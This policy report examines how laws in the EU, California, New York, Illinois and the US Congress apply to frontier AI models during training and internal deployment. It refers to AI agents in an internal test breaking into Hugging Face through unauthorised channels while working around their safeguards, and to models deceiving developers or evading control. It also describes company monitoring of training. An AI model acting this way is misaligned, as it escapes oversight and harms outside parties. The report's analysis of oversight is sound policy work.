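# Regulating AI Companies During Model Training and Internal Testing

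## How a frontier model is made, and where rules can apply before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most government rules for these models take effect at release, when a company makes a model available to anyone outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined American and European rules as they stood in 2025 and found that those rules deal mainly with systems that external users can access, where outsiders can see more of what goes on. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before the public can use them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

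During 2026, legislators, researchers and AI companies argued over whether the law should apply before a model's release. A development-stage control is any legal duty or power that applies while a company trains a model, tests it or uses it internally. What such a control could achieve depends on what can be observed and decided at each stage of development.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, is a convenient case to follow because the company documented its development in detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes in more than 240 pages how the company tested the model and what it found.

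### From plan to release

A company making a frontier model must first reserve large clusters of chips. The training run uses them to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in one continuous process. AI Frontiers put the cost of a frontier run at close to $1 billion in 2025. People inside the company know the run's planned size (counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations), its data and its start date. Outsiders may see a data centre and an entry in the company's accounts, but they can't tell from either what model the chips will train.

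At this point a company decides whether to begin pretraining, and it can delay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to better protect the model's parameters and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay.

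Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage. The model guesses how stretches of text from a very large body of data continue, and the training process compares each guess with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later guesses. The data for Mythos Preview came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. Engineers can watch the prediction error fall during the run. OpenAI has published a series of figures for its own models on one common measure of this error, perplexity. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), however, the figures come from the company's internal code and third parties cannot verify them. When pretraining ends, the company decides whether the result justifies the next stage and what precautions to take there. Early signs of very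 strong general capabilities during Mythos Preview's training changed how Anthropic later handled the model.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or operating a computer, and the training process adjusts it according to how its attempts score. Insiders have far more to examine at this stage because every attempt leaves a transcript. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and researchers read the results at many points during training. As of August 2026, OpenAI's system ran classifiers over the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produced. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and monitoring increased the computing needed for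 the monitored work by about 20%. These details come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Outsiders see none of this unless the company opens its records. When an RL run ends, the company decides whether to start another, larger one or move towards use. That August, OpenAI held back its largest planned frontier RL run while it trained and evaluated at smaller scale. It had already paused RL for two weeks on models intended for deployment.

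Internal testing covers experiments on a model's abilities and behaviour before release, by the company or by outsiders it admits. Anthropic tested several versions of its model, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. It also gave external groups, including government organisations, access to the model to study cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. These groups saw a good deal, but only at Anthropic's invitation, and everyone else had to wait for what the company chose to publish.

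After testing, a developer decides whether its staff may use the model. Anthropic had usually allowed this as soon as a saved version looked satisfactory in its tests during training. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review. It kept the model out of its agentic tools, in which a model acts on a computer by itself, while a team ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including a replay of a week of real requests from staff to coding agents. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation, and the company lifted the block. Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which came to light only once staff were using the model under monitoring.

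Internal deployment makes a model available only within the company that developed it. For Mythos Preview, it began on 24 February 2026. Internal deployment differs from testing in its purpose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as when employees "use models for practical work". Practical work requires wider access than testing does. OpenAI's staff can let a model reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same document. A company can monitor these sessions and collect complaints from employees, and Anthropic did both.

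Outsiders probably know least about a model while it is deployed only inside the company. They cannot try it, and they may not know that it exists. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will always appear first in internal deployment, which makes this stage a key source of both benefits and risks. Some laws now require developers to report on internal use.

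This stage ends when the company decides whether to release the model, and to whom. Anthropic's tests had shown that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and the company decided against general availability. On 7 April, exactly six weeks after internal use began, it published the system card and offered the model to partner organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, cites this interval of "at least six weeks" as an example of the gap between internal use and announcement. Release normally lets users, researchers and rivals check a company's claims against the model itself, but a restricted release lets only the partners do so.

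The boundary between internal deployment and release is less clear than the definitions suggest. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had decided to release the model to a small number of partners, but wrote in a footnote a few pages later that the model "has not been released". It had also given earlier versions to some external pilot users. A statute would have to specify whether giving pilot users or selected partners access counts as release.

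### Why the stages overlap

OpenAI requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. These reviews are a sensible way to organise decisions, but the activities before and after each one overlap in time.

Anthropic saves snapshots of a model at various points in training and tests them while training continues. Its staff received an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The company changed the training several times in response to reckless behaviour in similar versions, so for at least part of those six weeks it was training, testing and using the model at the same time. Anthropic also uses its risk assessments to decide whether and how to continue training.

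A rule that requires an assessment "before internal deployment" therefore has to specify which version of the model it covers and how large a change calls for a new assessment. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest a new risk report whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. This seems workable, but the developer would initially decide what counts as "substantially" more capable or riskier.

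The development of successive models also overlaps, because earlier models help to build later ones. Other models wrote part of the training data for Mythos Preview, and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its RL transcripts and was one of the models used to test it in simulated scenarios. Anthropic then used Mythos Preview to test itself, because it found the model far better than its predecessors at drawing out worrying behaviour. AI Frontiers lists other uses companies were exploring in 2025, such as designing the reward models that score attempts in RL and making training more efficient.

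Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems would build more capable successors, which would in turn build their own. It is called full recursive self-improvement when no human takes part. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of the company's warning threshold, the ability to compress two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model. A developer can use one model internally to help build the next, and a rule that applies only from release does not cover that use.

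### The forms a control can take

Controls on development range from a letter to a regulator to the power to shut down a run. In rising order of strength:

1. Notification: the company tells a public body that it is about to start a large training run or to use a new model internally.
2. Reporting: the company hands over what it knows, such as test results, risk assessments and accounts of serious incidents.
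3. Audit: an independent party checks the company's statements against its records, systems and models.
4. Embedded evaluators: outside assessors work inside the company with access close to an employee's and watch decisions as people make them.
5. A required safety case: the company must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting before it goes ahead.
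6. A waiting period: for a set time the company may not use a newly trained model to develop more capable ones.
7. A licence: the company needs an authority's permission before it trains, uses or releases a model.
8. An order to stop: an authority halts training or use that is already under way.

The ranking is rough. Notification, reporting, audit and embedded evaluators leave every decision with the company, while the other four can hold a model back. But a safety case before a demanding reviewer may constrain a company more than a short waiting period. A licence is arguably stronger than an order to stop, because it makes the company prove its case, while an order puts the burden of proof on the state.

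How strict a rule is is also a separate question from when it applies. A licence required at release does not regulate training, and the United States may have had something like one in mid-2026. A former White House staffer argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a nominally voluntary federal testing programme had become compulsory pre-approval in practice. He cited as evidence that the administration had revoked public access to one Anthropic model and was limiting the spread of an OpenAI one.

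Companies have voluntarily adopted milder versions of some of these controls. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines treat safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period after training for models that advance the frontier. During that period, staff may use the model for safety and security research if the company has judged it safe for internal use. Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Mynavi News adds that the responsible agency could extend it. OpenAI decides when to use its "Control Room", which IT之家 reports can cut off further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction.

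### Four positions and three questions

The narrowest position is that law should regulate only release and use. A similar position accepts that training and testing need rules but would let companies set them. Many people could hold both views. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is an example of company rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is another, and its April 2025 version required safeguards during development for any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability, regardless of plans for release.

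A third group wants compulsory reporting and outside inspection during development but would still let companies decide whether to proceed. The most demanding position would let governments block or slow training itself. Amodei's November 2026 proposals fall in this category because they would let authorities halt internal training and use as well as release. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and want to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

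These camps disagree on three questions. The first is whether serious harm can arise before release. If it cannot, rules at release are enough and earlier rules are an unnecessary burden. The second is whether companies will keep to voluntary restraint when they face competition, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that does not. The third is whether outsiders can see enough of what happens inside a lab to inspect it, let alone to know when to order a stop.

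## What existing law covers before a model is released

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that impose duties on frontier developers before release, although the New York and Illinois laws do not apply until 2027. These laws mostly require companies to provide information, such as a notice, a published safety policy, a periodic summary or a report after something goes wrong. None requires a company to ask permission before it starts a training run. The detailed account of what a particular model can do is usually due at release.

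### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" and adds stricter duties for those "with systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. According to a European Commission Q&A, the rules apply to companies that place such models on the EU market, wherever the companies are headquartered.

On a first reading, the EU AI Act does not regulate model development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

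Article 52 nevertheless creates a duty that can arise in the middle of training. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a consolidated text from July 2026. Notice can be required this early because companies plan their training and allocate computing capacity in advance, so they can tell before a run ends whether it will exceed the threshold, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

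The Commission takes the same view in its guidelines of July 2025. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the guidelines explicitly allow for notification before training is complete. They date a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*). A notice must include the estimated computation and how the provider estimated it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers of these models to notify the Commission "when developing" one.

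The duty to notify is hard to reconcile with the exemptions. A company could argue that a model still in training does not yet meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, so the company has nothing to notify. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the point. The Commission probably has the better argument, because the Act's reference to a threshold that a model *will* meet would have little purpose if the duty began only when the model reached the market.

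The Commission learns from a notice that a large model is coming, but not what the model can do. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, protect them against theft, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from development. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that providers must evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. Under that deadline, a company can still train and use a model for months before finishing the evaluation.

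The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers part of the period before release. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign, such as Meta, must show compliance by other adequate means. Kwon and Casper report that Measure 1.2 of the Code's safety and security commitments requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle". Signatories must evaluate a model again when the computation used to train or run it, or its access to tools, passes set thresholds. They must also report serious incidents at any stage, even for a model they never release. But under Measure 4.1 they define their own tiers of risk and decide what level of risk is acceptable.

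It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company only ever uses internally. Under Article 3(11), "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for one's own use, but the duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a *model* on the market. Kwon and Casper, following an earlier analysis by Matteo Pistillo, connect the two through Recital 97, under which a provider that builds its model into a system and puts the system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. Since internal use normally involves connecting a model to tools and company infrastructure, they think the Act reaches most frontier models in internal use. Although the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, it adds that models with systemic risk should always remain subject to the relevant obligations, which supports their reading. However, recitals only guide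 interpretation, and no court has yet tested the argument.

The European Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model through an interface or with access to the source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern a model's presence on the market. Article 93 does not mention halting a training run, though a request to reduce a systemic risk could in practice change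 how a company trains its models.

### Calculating whether a run crosses a threshold

A company can work out before training which of these laws its run will trigger. The usual approximation for the kind of model behind today's chatbots is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

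Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 2.4 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than a quarter of the 10^26 that California, New York and Illinois use. The run would pass the EU threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, roughly 42% of the way through. But the company knew from the start how large the run would be, so the two-week period would already have begun, arguably when the company committed the computing capacity.

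To exceed the American threshold, the company would have to use another 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train the same model, more than three times what pretraining used. All three state laws count compute from fine-tuning and RL towards the total, so a model could be below their threshold after pretraining and cross it during later training.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) provides the text. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so the law applies from the first day of the run. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more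 than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from deploying it.

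Several of the framework's ten required topics concern the period before release. The company must describe how it secures the weights (the parameters) of unreleased models and how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

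SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this. A company can be penalized for breaking the promises in its published framework, but it faces little risk if the framework is undemanding and the company follows it. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. This clause doesn't itself require them to assess the risk, although they must describe in their frameworks how they do so.

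A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition leaves out much of what could go wrong inside a company. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A company would have to report such deception even if the model had never left the company's network.

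The law also partly defines when release begins. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving outside testers access therefore does not count as deployment, but giving a model to partners who use it to secure their own software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, probably does. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

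Only California's Attorney General can enforce these duties, through a civil action, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.1% of what AI Frontiers estimates a frontier training run costs. The law gives no official the power to inspect a model or halt its training. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. These employees may be the state's best source of information about unreleased models.

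### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's definitions closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced a text enacted in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement.

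This requirement amounts to an entry in a register, though it sounds like a condition on training. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and need not name any model. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day. Another provision, which may matter more, lets a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York's duties could grow without another statute. A separate bill of May 2026 from Senator Andrew Gounardes, the New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, which neither California nor New York has done.

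In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which combines a filing requirement like New York's with an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit as the law's most significant departure from those of California and New York, which only require a company to describe how it uses outside assessors.

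The Illinois auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and may not have a financial stake in the company. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The audit covers the company's framework, its duties on internal use and its internal controls. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law but is not required to test a model. The state receives a redacted copy of the report.

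The three state laws differ mainly in their timing and in what they let the state check.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Filing needed to develop a model | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
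| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Annual |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Three gaps in the coverage of internal deployment

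In January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper compared the EU, California and New York rules with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three weaknesses in how these texts treat models that stay inside a company.

One problem is that the scope is ambiguous. California's statute refers to using a model "extensively internally" but never defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees, the number of weeks, or how far the company relies on the model's work. New York and Illinois copied the phrase without defining it. A developer could have hundreds of engineers working with a model every day and still call it testing.

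Another weakness is that the rules call for assessments at particular moments, while the company keeps changing the system. Section 22757.12(a)(6) of California's law leaves it to the developer to explain how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February, with further training, new tools and new workflows. By March the system's abilities may have changed considerably, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it never had to disclose any of them.

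The EU's Code of Practice deals with this problem more directly. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained new tools. Here too the provider decides what is material. Quarterly summaries set a minimum, but an internal deployment as short as that of Mythos Preview could begin and end between two of them.

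The remaining gap is regulators' lack of information. Under California's Section 22757.12(d), companies submit a "summary" of each risk assessment, so the state doesn't receive the underlying test data and has no technical way to check the company's account. In Europe, the Code's detailed Model Reports are due when a company places a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive the company's framework, a high-level description of its procedures.

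Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem. To establish that the law applies, a regulator needs to know how large a model is and how the company uses it. But the regulator often can't compel the company to provide those facts until it has established that the law applies.

Some recent provisions narrow this last gap. New York will be able to use its register to identify which companies to ask, and the Commission can learn about a particular model during training through notification under Article 52. The Illinois audit will let an outsider compare a company's statements about internal use with its records. These measures do little to clarify what counts as "extensive" use or to limit companies' freedom to decide which changes matter.

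### Two earlier attempts to regulate training

Two American measures from 2023 and 2024 dealt more directly with training than anything now in force in the United States. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports to the federal government from companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it against theft and attack, who held the model's weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well.

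In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule making this a quarterly report that would include training planned for the next six months. It never completed the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order gave the government advance notice but no say over whether a run went ahead. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to take precautions before training any model that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and make sure that they could carry out a full shutdown.

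SB 1047 would also have required the developer to assess the model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. That would have covered ordinary internal use without depending on a word like "extensively". If the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, the developer could not have used it for anything beyond those two purposes. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction.

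The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Goodwin describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. SB 53 kept the computing threshold and the idea of a written safety policy, but dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

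### Bills in Congress and the prospects for new law

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, would restore some of what the United States lost with the executive order. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on the day that Newsom signed SB 53. It would create a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. Section 4(a) would require developers to take part and, on request, to hand over code, training data and model weights, whether or not they had released the model. No enacted American law gives officials that kind of access.

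The bill's enforcement is weaker than this suggests. Section 4(b) would bar noncompliant developers from deploying a system, but the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore breach its duty to take part and run a very capable model internally for years without triggering the ban. Kwon and Casper think the department would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model.

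The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. In January 2026 it was still with the Senate Commerce Committee, and it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Both could do so, since neither's seat was up for election in November 2026. The bill would still normally need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and then the president's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto.

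The ban that Representative Casar and Senator Sanders want is far more demanding and would face the same obstacles. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass anything similar, according to the Daily Herald.

Federal action could also weaken the existing rules. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a federal statute with lighter duties might replace stricter state laws. Trump has issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the order does not itself displace those laws, and any challenge to them would need further action by agencies or the courts. All three states let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts only a standard that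 also requires independent audits.

Britain has no comparable statute. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but it relies on the companies' agreement and has no legal power to demand access.

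## The case for regulating only release and use

Existing law leaves companies largely free to train whatever models they like, and some economists, lawyers, developers and officials want to keep it that way. They think the law should begin only when a model reaches other people, but they disagree about what rules should apply then. Some want an outside body to test every frontier model before release. Others would add no general AI rules even at that point and would rely on existing laws on hiring, fraud and hacking.

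### Testing before release, or existing law

An essay in Observer from autumn 2026 argues for testing AI models before release. Its proposal would slow only the broad release of new models and let chipmakers, data centres and laboratories carry on at full speed. Regulators could run the tests, or the leading companies could agree on common standards and have peers or independent parties apply them. The essay cites China as a possible precedent because the country already requires security assessments of certain generative AI services, though Chinese regulators also use these assessments to control content.

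Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan in July 2026. He proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates brokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. Companies would share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. It would test the models for biological and security threats and check how well their guardrails withstand attempts to bypass them. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

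Hassabis only partly fits this position. He also wants frontier companies to meet internal security standards, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* adds that the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary. But his main instrument is access to the market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted something similar that summer, a federal agency that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. He has since asked for much more. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, had already called for "preflight" tests. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he welcomed Hassabis's plan, above all its use of independent experts.

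Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants far stricter limits on AI, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by thezvi, quotes the remark. Refusing market access keeps a model from customers, but the model stays on the company's servers, where staff can still use it.

The White House supports the other version of the position. In March, its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI and to work through existing regulators and industry-led standards. The framework, as quoted by PYMNTS, would also bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research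 group, similarly wants federal agencies to explain how existing statutes apply to AI, and wants Congress to override conflicting state laws on the design, development and training of models.

In practice, this means matching each harm to a law that already forbids it. *Freedom First*, by the libertarian group The Advocates, gives three examples: employment discrimination law covers a biased hiring tool, fraud law covers an AI-assisted scam, and defamation law covers a damaging deepfake. The writer Adam Thierer calls the underlying attitude "permissionless innovation". In his version, as Winter and Bullock describe it in *Radical Optionality*, government enforces existing laws and otherwise encourages companies to regulate themselves through non-binding standards.

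Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Two months later, he said the legal system for cyberattacks was already working well and mainly needed enforcement and some adaptation, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026).

### Harm through use

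Both versions rest on the claim that the public is harmed when somebody uses a model, rather than when a company trains it. The harm also depends on the setting. Libnanews points out that an error in a draft text and a wrong action in an operational system have very different consequences, even if the same model produces both. A regulator looking at a training run cannot know which of these uses will follow. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer that takes no side in the debate, advises lawmakers to identify the harm precisely and then find the actor best placed to prevent it. This principle seems to favour rules on use, since the actor best placed to prevent a biased hiring decision, for example, is often the employer.

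AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* develops the argument further. The newsletter belongs to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will spread through society at roughly the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. The essay lists three features that make a government measure "extraordinary" and so harder to justify:

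- It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate and have not yet seen.
- It burdens someone other than the person who does the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

A ban on releasing a model that criminals might misuse has at least the first two features. It also keeps the model from everyone with a legitimate use for it. The essay adds that such a ban would gain little time, because publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. Governments would do better to use those months to build resilience, meaning defences that still work once the capability is widespread. The essay raises little objection to voluntary testing before release, since a short delay gives defenders a head start.

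The strength of this argument depends on how bad the harm could be. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026). Someone with that view can leave courts and regulators to deal with AI's harms as they appear. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* contains the best reply for anyone less confident. When a chemical plant explodes, victims can draw on insurance, bonds and compensation funds, which work only if somebody can pay for the damage. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some AI companies warn of, so the law would have to act beforehand. This reply rules out relying on liability alone, but it doesn't show that the law must act before *release*, because a strict test at release would also come before the catastrophe.

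Both versions are harder to defend when harm occurs without a user. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations, communicating through unauthorised channels and working around their safeguards. No customer was involved, and a test at release would have come too late. The principle of burdening the person who does the harm also counts against regulating only release and use in this case, because OpenAI was running the agents and was best placed to contain them.

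Delangue answers that hacking is already illegal, but existing law covers only part of the problem. Hugging Face could in principle sue for damages. However, the main federal hacking statute punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and it is hard to say who at OpenAI intended the break-in, so a prosecutor might have no one to charge.

Existing law also has older gaps. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the United States has for decades stretched laws written for other industries to cover new technology. Congress protected video rental records in 1988, after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history, but never passed a general privacy law for companies. A policy that relies on sector law would leave all such gaps in place.

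An alternative is to regulate the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to apply frontier AI rules to large developers, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, because rules tied to models or uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development. Such a law would not have to classify each model or predict each use, but it would regulate work inside the laboratory, which supporters of release-only rules want to avoid.

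The argument's strength depends on the type of harm. It seems right for discrimination, fraud and most misuse by outsiders, because the relevant facts exist only once someone is using the system. It is much weaker when a company's own AI agent causes the damage.

### Judging research before anyone has done it

Companies train experimental models partly because they don't know what those models will be able to do, and regulators know even less. The economist Roland Fryer made a similar point in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026. According to aritang's *WSJ Opinion*, Fryer said that regulators always lack some information and that companies, especially startups, may not know how risky their own systems are. An official who had to approve research in advance would therefore be guessing, and would usually find it safest to refuse.

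The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, published on Overcoming Bias, that people mostly learn to control things by observing examples and trying to control them, so keeping powerful AI from existing would also hold back knowledge of how to control it. He also thinks regulation works best against concrete failures in a stable field, and that it would work badly for AI because the field is changing and the fears about it are vague.

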